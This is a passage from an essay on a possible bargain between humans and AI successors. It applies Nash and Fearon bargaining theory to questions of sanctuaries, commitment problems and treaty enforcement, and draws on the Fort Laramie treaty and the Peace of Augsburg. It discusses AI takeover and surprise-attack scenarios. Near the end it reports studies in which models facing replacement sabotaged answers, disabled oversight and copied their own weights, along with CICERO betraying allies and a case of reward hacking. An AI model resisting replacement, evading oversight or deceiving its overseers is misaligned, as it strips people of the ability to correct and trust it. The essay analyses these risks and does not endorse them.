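| 5% | 0.1% | 0.098% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.067% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules differ most at around 0.2%. There, Nash's rule gives humanists everything they want and successionists only half of their best attainable gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each side two-thirds of its best attainable gain.

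Even very weak humanists do much better with a deal than without one. If their chance of winning a fight is 0.05%, a deal is worth 0.25 to them and a fight is worth 0.0005, so the deal is 500 times better. The threshold is always about twice the share that would satisfy them, so it would be lower than 0.2% if they wanted less. Humanists who wanted only one galaxy out of 20 billion would get it as long as their chance of winning was above one in ten billion.

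Humanists who always want more would get a larger share. On the logarithmic scale described earlier, where each tenfold increase in stars adds the same value, humanists with even odds would get about 2.2% of the stars under Nash's rule and 4.8% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill who know each other's tastes. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. That doesn't fit well with two camps that might go to war, so the calculation above treats war as the default.

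A weighted version of Nash's rule can account for unequal bargaining skill by giving one side's gain more influence on the result. If humanists had one-tenth of the total weight, they would get about a tenth of *p* instead of half, up to the same limit of 0.1%. They would need a *p* of about 1% to get all they wanted.

Damage makes a bigger difference. If a war would ruin 10% of all resources, successionists would gain at least that much from peace, and humanists with a 0.05% chance of winning would get their full 0.1%. They would get it even with no chance of winning, provided they could still put up a fight that destructive. Their share depends on how much successionists would lose by fighting, whether through defeat or damage. This creates a separate problem, because it gives each side a reason to worsen the default on purpose.

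It may be unclear what the default is if talks fail. Humans run the world today, and if that continued, humanists who wanted only a 0.1% share would already have everything they wanted, so successionists would have nothing to offer them. Successionists will describe the default as a race that AI is winning, while humanists will describe it as a world in which humans can still refuse AI successors.

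An arbitrator might prefer a default that ignores power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face a similar choice when they use Nash's rule to advise one person who is torn between moral theories. No fact settles what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several defaults, including the worst available outcome by each theory's own standards. Using that default for the two camps would give humans a 0.1% share, however weak they were. But a side that expected to win a fight would have to accept the default voluntarily.

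The calculation also assumes that power stays the same until both sides have carried out the deal.

### Do the powerful trade with the weak?

When someone suggests that a very powerful AI might trade with people rather than kill them, a common reply is "We don't trade with ants". The idea is that humans are so much more capable than ants that we have no use for anything they could offer, and could take it if we did.

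Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this is wrong about ants. They could clean pipes, mend cracks, chase away other insects or just leave our kitchens. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. We can't force ants to do most of this work, since all we can do to them is kill them and take their crumbs. Both sides would gain if we could offer them a plate of honey in the garden to leave the house. In her view, we don't make such trades because we can't talk to ants, but AI systems can talk to us.

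Grace concedes that AI will probably eventually be able to do everything humans can, whereas ants can do many things that we can't. But she points out that even a creature with no skills can be worth paying to move out of the way, if the alternative is the trouble of killing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the pessimistic side in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answering supporters of e/acc who expect superintelligent AI to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. For an AI collecting all the rest, sparing that much would be like Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that being able to afford $77 easily doesn't mean Arnault will send it to you, and that the same reasoning applies to an AI and Earth's sunlight.

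Optimists sometimes answer with the economic law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and Sylvania makes most of the hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But the law assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but people slaughtered many of them because their work was worth less than their feed. An AI might likewise get more from Earth's sunlight than from anything humans could make with it.

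*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* makes the same distinction. Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have guarantees that protect them, but it doesn't provide those guarantees. Suppose people can make 100 cat videos a day, and an AI could make 500 with the energy they use to make one. With all their energy, the AI could make 50,000 a day, so it might try to seize that energy even if its chance of success were tiny.

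The ants argument is therefore strongest when humans can neither win nor do much damage, which is the bottom row of the table. Above that row, even humans whose labour is worthless can bargain by offering not to resist. A war that delayed an AI civilisation by ten years would put about 30 galaxies out of its reach. By Nash's rule, humans who could cause that delay and no other harm could get about 15 galaxies for keeping the peace. Yudkowsky's best reply would be that a superintelligence could remove humans so quickly that it lost nothing. Grace's reply works for strong AIs that could not yet do that.

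### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Tomasik's comparison with insurance also shows why timing matters, because owners have to insure a house before it burns down. If each side is equally likely to win, agreeing now on a 0.1% human share gives both nearly everything they want and insures each against defeat. If they wait until everyone knows who has won, the winner has nothing to gain from a deal and may refuse one. Neither side can therefore expect more from waiting than from a fight.

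The insurance also protects successionists. If humanists won without a deal, they would lose little by giving away the distant galaxies, but they would not have to, and they might have other uses for them.

Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends on how power is distributed and on what would happen without an agreement, and that both can change. Suppose humanists have a 5% chance of winning today, and everyone expects this to fall to 0.05% in ten years. By Nash's rule, they would get 0.1% of all resources now and 0.025% later, so they should hurry. Successionists would gain only 0.075% by stalling. If stalling carried a 2% risk of a fight while humanists still had a 5% chance of winning, it would lose successionists about 0.1% on average, so they would also do better to sign now.

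Two sides that value resources linearly would still gain nothing from insuring each other. Early bargaining also requires people to speak for parties that may not exist yet, including the AIs that would inherit the successionists' share.

### Comparing values without a common unit

Humanists might say that extinction would be far worse than the loss of a few galaxies. Successionists might answer that those galaxies could hold more happiness than humanity has ever known. Comparing these losses requires a unit that measures both, and no one has found one that both sides must accept.

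A case adapted from *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) shows the difficulty. A flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and you can save only one group. One moral view, based on Peter Singer's, counts every animal equally. Another, based on Shelly Kagan's, counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Suppose you add the two views' scores for each option. If a giraffe is worth 1 on both views, saving the giraffes scores 10 + 10 = 20 and saving the canaries scores 20 + 5 = 25, so saving the canaries is better. If a canary is worth 1 on both views, a giraffe is worth 4 on the second, so saving the giraffes scores 10 + 40 = 50 and saving the canaries scores 20 + 20 = 40, which makes saving the giraffes better. The result depends on which animal is used as the unit, and neither view gives a reason to choose one over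 the other.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules avoid this problem, because each side can use whatever scale it likes. Multiplying one side's scores by ten multiplies every product in Nash's rule by ten, so the same deal still has the largest product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses each side's gain as a fraction of its best possible gain, and those fractions don't change either.

Other natural rules do need a common unit for the two sides' scores. One gives both sides equal gains, so humanists with a 5% chance of winning would get about 0.01%. If successionists scored total victory as 10 instead of 1, the human share would rise to about 0.054%, even though neither side's preferences had changed. Another rule maximises the sum of the two scores. On the original scales, it gives humans 0.1% even if they have no power, but if successionists scored total victory as 10,000, humans would get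 nothing.

Splitting space in proportion to power also needs no common unit and sounds fair, but with even odds, humans would get half of everything and use only 0.1%, while successionists would do no better than in a fight. Kaczmarek and colleagues have a similar worry about dividing resources among moral theories in proportion to one's confidence in each. In the full version of the mineshaft case, splitting the bricks between the two shafts kills all the animals. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the theories bargain instead.

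Nash's rule uses no common unit to compare the two sides' stakes, so it can't give humanists extra weight for having more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for a person torn between moral theories, bargaining is worse than at least one version of the rival method, which averages the theories' scores on a common scale. They say the choice isn't clear-cut.

Both bargaining rules still require numbers for how much each outcome is worth within each view, which means establishing how a humanist would compare a guaranteed galaxy with an even chance of everything. Some people can't or won't make such comparisons, and Ord allows that some moral theories treat certain options as incomparable. Kıbrıs reports a result by the economist Lloyd Shapley that, with two parties and only their rankings to go on, the only rules left are to let one side dictate or never to agree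 at all.

### Bluffing about needs and strength

Nash assumed that each side knows what the other wants, but in practice each has reasons to exaggerate. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union negotiating a tariff, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a country that hopes to join. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one. If both value every step equally, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 0.5. If the country is more cautious, meaning that it values the first steps most and dislikes gambles, it gets only about 0.33. The country therefore gains by pretending to value every step equally. The Union can do the same, so both act less cautious than they are.

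Humanists could likewise claim to need 10% of all resources when 0.1% would satisfy them. With even odds, Nash's rule would give them 10%. They would have little immediate use for the extra 9.9%, but might like to keep it in reserve for their descendants. Successionists could bluff about the odds. If they privately thought humanists had a 5% chance of winning but convinced humanists it was 0.1%, the human share would fall by half.

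Bluffing can prevent a deal as well as change its terms. Humanists might insist on at least 1% while successionists refuse to give more than 0.5%. The talks might then collapse, even though both sides would have accepted 0.1%.

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other, and either value could be higher. If a procedure is voluntary for both and needs no outside subsidy, it can't guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. In a standard example, each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Under the best possible procedure, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 higher, so they miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales. The missed sales are the ones with the least to gain, and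 they account for only about 16% of the possible benefit.

The theorem applies when the parties can't be sure that a deal would benefit both, which is fairly good news for humanists who want little. Suppose successionists know only that humanists need somewhere between 0.1% and 1%, and that the odds of winning a fight are about even. They could offer 1% without finding out the exact amount, and every such humanist would accept. Successionists might give away ten times as much as necessary, but they would keep 99%, which is far better than the gamble of fighting. When both sides want nearly everything, the only gain from a deal may be the damage they avoid, and a little bluffing could easily wipe that out.

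### Who counts as a party?

The bargain so far has had two parties, but each camp contains many people. If every faction had an equal vote, a camp could gain by splitting. At a 0.05% chance of winning, nine humanist groups with identical wishes, facing one successionist group, would together get 0.045%, while a single humanist group would get 0.025%. The weighted version of Nash's rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use prevents this, because a party that splits must also divide its weight. But someone still has to decide how much weight each camp gets.

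One way to set the shares is to count people. Polls suggest that humanists would then have most of the weight, at least among Americans. But if AIs were counted too, humans could have almost no weight. Bentham's Bulldog takes from Bostrom a figure of a quadrillion digital minds for every human. With those numbers and even odds in a fight, humans would get barely more than 0.05%, which is worth no more to them than fighting. Anyone who could copy digital minds could also increase their own side's bargaining weight.

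Another answer is to count whoever can block a deal. A few AI companies can do this now, because they control the most advanced systems and could keep developing them whatever the rest of the world agreed. Governments can too, if they are willing to use the law or force. Most of the public can block a deal only through a government, and many people can't do even that. The companies don't represent successionists well, since many of their staff want humans to survive and their investors may care mainly about profit.

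AI systems would become parties in this sense once they could resist or refuse to cooperate. Human successionists can't just agree to a deal on their behalf, because an AI might want something that neither camp values. What the AI would get without a deal would then matter, and a deal between the two human camps might leave it with strong reason to fight.

Being in the majority would add little to humanists' share without a better chance of winning a fight. If they had nearly all the weight but only a 0.05% chance of winning, their share would rise from 0.025% to at most 0.05%, because successionists would rather fight than give up more. To get a larger share, humanists would have to use their numbers to gain power, for instance by electing governments that could stop an AI company from going ahead alone.

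## Why might a bargain fail that both sides prefer to conflict?

Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two rivals should nearly always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why even rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. He imagines two players dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both would be better off with any split that gave each of them more than $30.

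Fearon considers three explanations. Private information lets each side bluff about its strength or resolve. A commitment problem arises when a side can't credibly promise to keep a deal because it would later gain by breaking it. Finally, the sides may want something that can't be divided, such as a throne.

Humanists and successionists could bluff about many things, but the commitment problem is probably harder to solve, because it would remain even if each side knew everything about the other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He expects commitment problems to be especially likely between these systems and humans, mainly because AI is gaining power so quickly.

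### When one side is getting stronger

In Fearon's example, the odds of winning never change. Suppose instead that the players divide $100 every year, and that a fight would permanently destroy a tenth of the money and give the winner the rest. One player has a 50% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 10% chance from next year on. If she fights now, she can expect $45 a year. Both players would rather split the money evenly forever, since each would then get $50 a year.

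But from next year, her rival could expect $81 a year from a fight (90% of $90), so he won't settle for less. The most he can credibly offer her is all $100 this year and $19 a year afterwards. Over four years or more, she does better by fighting now.

Powell's general rule, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the weakening side would lose more by waiting than peace would save. In the paper's example, a patient player will fight if her chance of winning is about to drop by more than roughly 11 percentage points.

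This can happen without either player being greedy or misinformed. Fearon points out that the weakening side may fear the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders had this fear about Russia in 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He adds that Germany's fear probably made war more likely but was not enough to cause it.

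A concession can also shift power by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, largely because it expected him to use them to demand more. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the weaker side never has a reason to fight as long as each concession shifts the balance only slightly, so it can lose a great deal of territory peacefully. Fighting breaks out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a large shift in power. Giving AI systems one government job after another might resemble the small concessions, while launching the first superintelligence would be more like giving up the mountain pass.

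### How human leverage could run out

Humanists have a lot of leverage today because they can pass laws, refuse to work on AI or cut off the power to data centres. Suppose they agree to stop resisting AI successors in return for a sanctuary. They have to do their part first, because they probably can't take power back once the successors have it. The successors would then have to maintain the sanctuary for as long as agreed. Bargaining early can get humanists better terms, but those terms help only if the successors still honour them when humans are weak.

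Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, identifies two sources of human leverage: AI may depend on what people supply, and people may be able to harm it. Suppose AI no longer needs people and doesn't care about them. Mohseni proves that for a deal to appeal to the AI and still leave people better off than they were before AI, the share of its output they need must be smaller than the share they could destroy.

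This is encouraging for humanists who want little. If they need only 0.1% of all resources, the successors would prefer a deal that gives them this share to a conflict in which humans can do more than 0.1% damage. But the same damage matters less as the AI economy grows. Wrecking half the world's data centres would be a disaster for AI systems that depended on them, but hardly noticeable to a civilisation spread across a million galaxies.

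Mohseni also warns that a peaceful bargain that both sides accept can still leave humans worse off than if they had never built AI. Humans might accept it because without a bargain they might lose land and energy to AI and end up even worse off.

The shift in power could be sudden. Goldstein notes that AI systems can gain new abilities abruptly even when data and computing power grow steadily, and that AI might improve itself. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that what humans can still win or lose depends on what happens during the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

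Humanists who expect to lose their leverage have a reason to use it while they can, by banning advanced AI or even attacking data centres. Countries could face the same temptation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to warn of war in the period before one country builds superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage gained from AI. This would be hard if the rivals were confident that it would both gain and abuse such an advantage, but if they were unsure, even partial reassurance might prevent an attack.

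Striking first can be tempting even when the balance of power is stable. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. When two clubs meet at a fair every year, a club that is cheated can punish the other the next year, but a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate. Peace between humans and AIs would have the same weakness if one side could wipe out the other in a surprise attack.

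An attack would be more tempting if it caused little delay or damage. For a successionist who wants as many galaxies as possible, leaving humans one galaxy is about as bad as a delay of three or four months. AIs with the same values would therefore not benefit from an attack that set them back by a year, but they would gain a galaxy if they could remove humanity in an afternoon without any damage.

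### Promises on behalf of AIs that don't exist yet

A successionist might sign a deal sincerely today, but AIs that had never agreed to it would have to carry it out. They might not share the signatory's values, or might regard the deal as a mistake by less intelligent beings. Powell mentions a similar problem in politics, where one Congress can't bind the next.

The first AIs might honour the deal but fail to bind their successors. Mohseni models a population of AI systems in which the versions that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Concern for humans then lasts only if someone reliably penalises the versions that lack it. AIs that used the solar system's resources could therefore outcompete AIs that left it alone.

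In most contracts, the threat of having to pay damages gives each party a reason to keep its word. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humans and AIs could use enforceable contracts for ordinary trade, but not for a promise never to destroy each other. If either side broke that promise, there would be "no one left in the aftermath to sue", and no sum of money could compensate an extinct species.

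### How reliable does the promise have to be?

Suppose humanists could block succession with probability *p* and would lose everything if they failed. Successionists promise them a sanctuary that would satisfy them completely. The successors will keep this promise with probability *q*, and humanists lose everything if the successors break it. Accepting is then worth *q* to humanists and refusing is worth *p*, so they should accept only if *q* is above *p*. If they have a 30% chance of blocking succession, for instance, they need to be more than 30% confident that the successors will keep the promise.

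Suppose humanists have a probability *p* of blocking succession, but the struggle would destroy a fraction *d* of what they value even if they won. Refusing the bargain would then be worth *p*(1 − *d*) to them. If *p* is 30% and *d* is 10%, they should accept any promise they think is more than 27% likely to be kept.

The possibility that AIs would be kind without a deal makes refusing one more attractive. If there is a 20% chance that victorious AIs would give defeated humans a sanctuary anyway, refusing is worth 30% plus a fifth of the remaining 70%, or 44%. Accepting is better only if it gives humans a more than 44% chance of a sanctuary, whether the AIs provide it out of kindness or because they promised to.

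Successionists can't overcome distrust by offering more. Humanists who would be fully satisfied with one galaxy gain nothing from a promise of ten if the successors are just as likely to break it. When *q* is below *p*, no sanctuary is large enough to make these humanists accept the bargain. Successionists would do better to offer one galaxy and make the promise more believable.

Humanists with little power may have reason to accept even an unreliable promise. If their chance of blocking succession, *p*, is only 1%, they should accept a promise that they think the successors will probably break, as long as the chance that it holds, *q*, is above 1%. But if the successors would keep their word only because they fear human resistance, *q* will depend on how much power humans have left after succession, while *p* depends on how much they have now. Humanists with a lot of power today would then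 have good reason to refuse, unless they had some other reason to trust the successors, such as good evidence about the AIs' values or a way to enforce the deal.

The value of *q* also depends on how long the promise has to last. This table assumes the same chance of a breach in every century.

| Chance of a breach per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | A million years | A billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
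| 1 in 100 | 90% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | Almost certain | 99.999% | 99% |

Someone who mainly wants a safe home for people alive today can accept a much less reliable promise than someone who wants humanity to last as long as the stars.

The same arithmetic applies to blocking succession. A ban on advanced AI that had a 1% chance of failing each century would have only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) similarly object that the usual account of preventive war doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. Humanists who stopped one AI company would still face the next. So *p* should include only their chance of blocking succession for as long as they would want the sanctuary to last. That makes refusing the bargain less attractive than it looks just after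 a victory.

### Successionists who are asked to wait

Humanists might instead ask successionists to wait, and promise to allow succession later. Successionists would lose only about 3,000 galaxies by waiting 1,000 years, but with even a 1% chance that humans would never allow succession, they would lose 200 million on average. So they would worry far more about whether humans would keep their promise than about the length of the delay.

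Successionists have reason to worry that humans would break a promise to hand over power later. The people who made the promise would be long dead, and later generations might see no reason to honour it. If the deal required AIs to pass a test of readiness, humans could keep making the test harder. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests waiting perhaps "as little as 1,000 years" before letting AI rapidly improve itself, but the delay is meant to let humanity keep much more of the universe, which is what many successionists would fear.

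A similar condition applies to successionists. If they have an even chance of getting everything without a deal, they should agree to wait only if they are at least slightly more than 50% confident that humans will eventually let AI have nearly everything. The extra confidence makes up for the delay and any share humans keep.

AI systems might distrust humans for similar reasons. Salib and Goldstein argue that, as AI becomes more capable, humans can't credibly promise to respect basic AI rights, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. An AI that expected humans to change their minds would have a reason to resist while it could.

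A broken promise to allow succession would usually be less final than a broken promise to protect humans. People who refused to allow succession in the year 3000 could still agree to it in 3100, but AIs that exterminated humanity couldn't undo it. However, a long ban might close the laboratories and chip factories that successionists would need to build AI without permission, so they would have less leverage each time they asked.

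### Can two sides share control of a superintelligence?

If the first superintelligence will decide how everyone uses the stars, the two camps may feel they can't divide control of it. Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes cause many wars, because rivals can usually pay each other, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to decide which family gets a construction contract. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates for the Spanish throne could in theory have ruled in alternate years, but custom, rather than the nature of a throne, prevented it.

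Powell goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A fight is a destructive lottery, so both sides should prefer to draw lots with the same odds. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway. Powell compares this to a business dispute, in which arbitration saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

A lottery for control of superintelligence would give the loser an enormous incentive to cheat. If the losing side owned the data centres, it would have to hand them over to people who might use them to end everything it cared about. Taking turns would be even less practical, because the side that went first might be too powerful to remove when its turn ended.

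Joint control might work better than dividing control. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of the risks AI poses to society, suggests that technical ways of sharing control of powerful AI could prevent wars over its use. It proposes research on an AI mediator that would suggest plans to two people, either of whom could walk away if they disliked the plans. Humanists and successionists might similarly build an AI that neither side could redirect alone and have it carry out their agreed division. But both sides would have to trust the AI to keep to the agreement once it was more powerful than they were.

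### The Fort Laramie treaty

Teaching American History's *Are Treaties Perpetual?* describes the Sioux of the northern Great Plains as negotiating with the United States from a position of strength, but the deal they made did not last. In 1866 and 1867, under Red Cloud, they fought to keep settlers off land that earlier treaties had recognised as theirs. The United States made peace in 1868 and, according to ND Studies' *The Treaties of Fort Laramie, 1851 & 1868*, promised to close the Bozeman Trail and the forts along it.

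The treaty reserved about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux, as Justice Harry Blackmun recounts in the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980). The Sioux couldn't give up any of this land unless three-quarters of their adult men signed.

After an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874, miners rushed in. At first the army tried to keep them out. The government offered $6 million for the hills, but Sioux leaders wanted at least $70 million. In November 1875, President Grant secretly decided that soldiers should stop resisting the miners.

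The Sioux defeated General Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army soon forced many of them back to the reservation and took their weapons and horses. They now depended on government food. Congress refused to pay for more food unless they gave up the Black Hills. Only 10% of the adult men signed the agreement to give up the land, but Congress made it law in 1877.

The Sioux could not sue over their claim until Congress allowed it in 1920, and they lost the case in 1942. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus 5% annual interest from 1877, a total of about $105 million. The Sioux want the land instead and have refused the money, which has grown with interest to well over $1 billion.

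This case closely fits Powell's account. The treaty was hard to enforce once the Sioux had lost their military strength, and the discovery of gold gave the United States much more to gain by breaking it. The signature requirement didn't help, because the government could ignore it. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with treaties with Native Americans. Similarly, a deal with human successionists would be worth little if their AI successors could overrule it.

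The comparison with the Sioux is too gloomy in some ways. Gold made the Black Hills more valuable than most other land, whereas the solar system would be a tiny and fairly ordinary part of an AI civilisation's resources. People may also be able to influence what their successors value, while the Sioux had no say in what American settlers wanted. However, AIs would start in the solar system, so they might want its materials before they could reach others.

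The comparison with the Sioux is too hopeful in other ways. The Sioux survived, and some officials and judges in the country that had wronged them eventually took their side. Even so, they took more than a century to win an award, and it wasn't one they wanted. Humans who lost their sanctuary might not survive to make a claim.

### The Peace of Augsburg

The Peace of Augsburg lasted much longer. In 1555 the Catholic and Lutheran rulers of the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, agreed that each prince could choose one of the two faiths for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. Many on each side believed that the other was leading souls to hell, which they thought much worse than bad government, yet the Empire avoided a general religious war for 63 years.

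The agreement covered only Catholics and Lutherans. Some princes later became Calvinists, who had no clear protection under it. A deal between humanists and successionists would leave a similar gap if AIs developed values that neither camp had expected.

The sides also disagreed about whether a bishop who became a Protestant had to give up the territory he ruled. Catholics insisted that he did, but Protestants never fully accepted this rule. In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne converted and tried to keep his lands. Success would have given Protestants four of the seven votes for choosing an emperor, so a single conversion threatened to shift power suddenly. Catholic forces drove him out in a war that lasted about five years.

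In 1618 a Protestant revolt in Bohemia began the Thirty Years' War, which killed millions of people. By 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II was winning and ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552. He said he was enforcing the Augsburg settlement, but he interpreted its disputed terms in his own side's favour. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 finally gave Calvinists legal protection. It also made 1624 the reference year for religious rights in much of the Empire, so a prince who changed his faith could no longer force most of his subjects to follow.

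The contrast with Fort Laramie suggests that a balance of power matters more than solemn wording, although two cases can't prove it. For decades after 1555, Catholic and Protestant princes both had armies and allies, so each side could punish the other for breaking the agreement. Humans in a sanctuary might have no such power. Both sides also survived the failure of the princes' agreement and negotiated a better one, which humans might not be able to do.

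## What could make the promises hold?

Catholic and Protestant princes kept the Peace of Augsburg for decades largely because each side could punish the other for breaking it. Humans in a sanctuary probably couldn't punish a civilisation of superintelligent AIs, so they would need some other protection. An AI could enforce the treaty, or people could design the successors to keep it. An attack across great distances might take too many resources, and trade might make peace more profitable than war. Some AIs might keep a promise for reasons of their own.

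### An AI that enforces the treaty

Treaties often fail because their signatories die or later leaders give different orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that institutions run by AGI could pursue the same goals indefinitely. Such an institution would have to preserve a record of what its founders wanted, carry out their wishes and prevent anyone from disrupting it. Past institutions changed because foreigners intervened, leaders aged and died, or new technology favoured new values. An AI doesn't age, and people can copy it exactly.

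MacAskill describes how this might work. The founders write a constitution, which could be very complex, and train an AI to understand it and to make enforcing it a goal. They also give the AI enough power to enforce it. Perhaps every military and police robot is built to obey the constitution, report any robot that doesn't, and let the AI settle disputes. The founders store copies of the AI in many places in case someone destroys one. The AIs doing the daily work will learn and change, so the founders' heirs can reload the original to check that the newer ones still have the same goals. MacAskill compares reloading the original to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

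Two rival powers could enforce a treaty if each could verify that all the military and police AIs on both sides would uphold it. For example, robot soldiers trained to uphold the Fort Laramie treaty would have kept miners out of the Black Hills even after President Grant secretly decided to stop enforcing the ban.

Enforcement of this kind would address the shift in power that makes promises to humans hard to keep, because the successors' own forces would protect humans however weak they became. But the treaty would have to take effect while humans were still strong enough to insist on it. It would also have to cover every AI capable of fighting a war, since a company that secretly trained a stronger system could defeat the enforcer. The enforcer would therefore have to watch all advanced computing, and many humanists would dislike that much surveillance.

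The plan is also close to circular. If people could train an AI to uphold a treaty for a billion years, and could confirm by examining it that they had succeeded, they could probably train the successors themselves to uphold it. Otherwise, they would be giving control of every army to an AI they couldn't trust. An enforcer with one narrow goal might be easier to inspect than a successor with a full set of values, but it would have to keep changing to stay strong enough to restrain successors that kept improving.

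Reloading the original AI would show whether later versions had drifted, but it might not settle questions the founders never considered. For example, if people in the sanctuary uploaded their minds to computers, the AI would have to decide whether they were still the humans it was supposed to protect.

### The price of a permanent mistake

An enforcer that never failed would also enforce its founders' mistakes, and it could become permanent even if they had meant it to be temporary. MacAskill imagines a world government that can make itself very likely to last 10 years. It uses those years to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40, until nobody can remove it. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

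Whether a treaty can last forever depends on how quickly the risk of a breach falls. If the risk stays constant, the treaty is bound to fail eventually. If the risk starts at 1% a century and halves every century, the risks add up to 2%, and the treaty has a 98% chance of never failing. If the risk is instead 1% in the first century, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on, the risks add up without limit. The treaty is then bound to fail eventually, but it still has about an 85% chance of lasting a billion years.

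This should encourage humanists who want a permanent home, but bad terms could last just as long. People negotiating in the next few years would know very little about which AIs can feel anything or what a good future would contain. MacAskill also worries that the power to design new minds could stop moral progress. Science is said to advance as younger people with better ideas replace their elders. If moral progress works the same way, it may depend on creating new minds without fixing their opinions in advance.

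There is a good case for making the sanctuary permanent at once and the handover permanent only in stages, as people learn more about the successors. Successionists who later regretted promising humans a galaxy would have lost one part in 20 billion of what they wanted. But if humans permanently gave up all the other galaxies and then found that the successors felt nothing, or were using those galaxies for something horrible, the loss could be nearly everything.

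Successionists would worry that humans might never complete the last stage. The enforcing AI could help by holding both sides to a test they had agreed on in advance, and a copy of it could travel on every spacecraft, beyond the reach of human courts. But if the two sides knew too little when they wrote the test, they might have chosen the wrong one.

MacAskill suggests making new global agreements explicitly temporary. That would suit most of the terms, but not a promise to let humans live, because humans would have nothing left to bargain with when the promise expired. The camps could instead allow any clause to change if both sides consented. But humans could then be persuaded to consent by much cleverer AIs, or pressured into it, as Congress pressured the Sioux by withholding food.

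### Building the promise into the successors

People could try to make the successors want to keep the deal, instead of guarding them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose preferences their designers can choose, and he points out that a ruler who knows his subjects will never rebel doesn't need to watch them. An AI that wanted to leave the solar system to humans, and wanted to keep that preference, would also refuse to let anyone remove it and would pass it on to the AIs it built.

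This might counter the problem Mohseni describes, in which AIs that keep more for themselves spread faster than AIs that care about humans. But it would work only if nearly every AI had the preference from the start, or if the AIs that had it restrained the rest.

Developers would first need a reliable way to give an AI a particular goal. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which researchers wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. It learned to turn the red brick upside down instead. An AI rewarded for respecting a sanctuary might similarly learn to respect only the parts its trainers measured.

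AI systems have also betrayed people's trust in experiments and games. CICERO, an AI that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, does better than the average skilled human, and Salib and Goldstein attribute this partly to its habit of persuading people to form alliances that it then breaks. They also describe two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. The models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable the researchers' oversight, and copied what they believed to be their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to outside servers.

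These results bear only indirectly on whether an AI would keep a treaty. Betraying an ally is often a good move in Diplomacy, so a system built to win the game could be expected to learn it. The models in the two studies weren't breaking an agreement, and the studies date from 2024, which is old for AI research. The successors would be most tempted to break a treaty when they could take the whole solar system and nobody could punish them. An AI that cuts corners in its daily work might still take a treaty seriously, just as people who pad their expense claims can be loyal friends, and an AI that never cut corners might have been waiting until it had more to gain.

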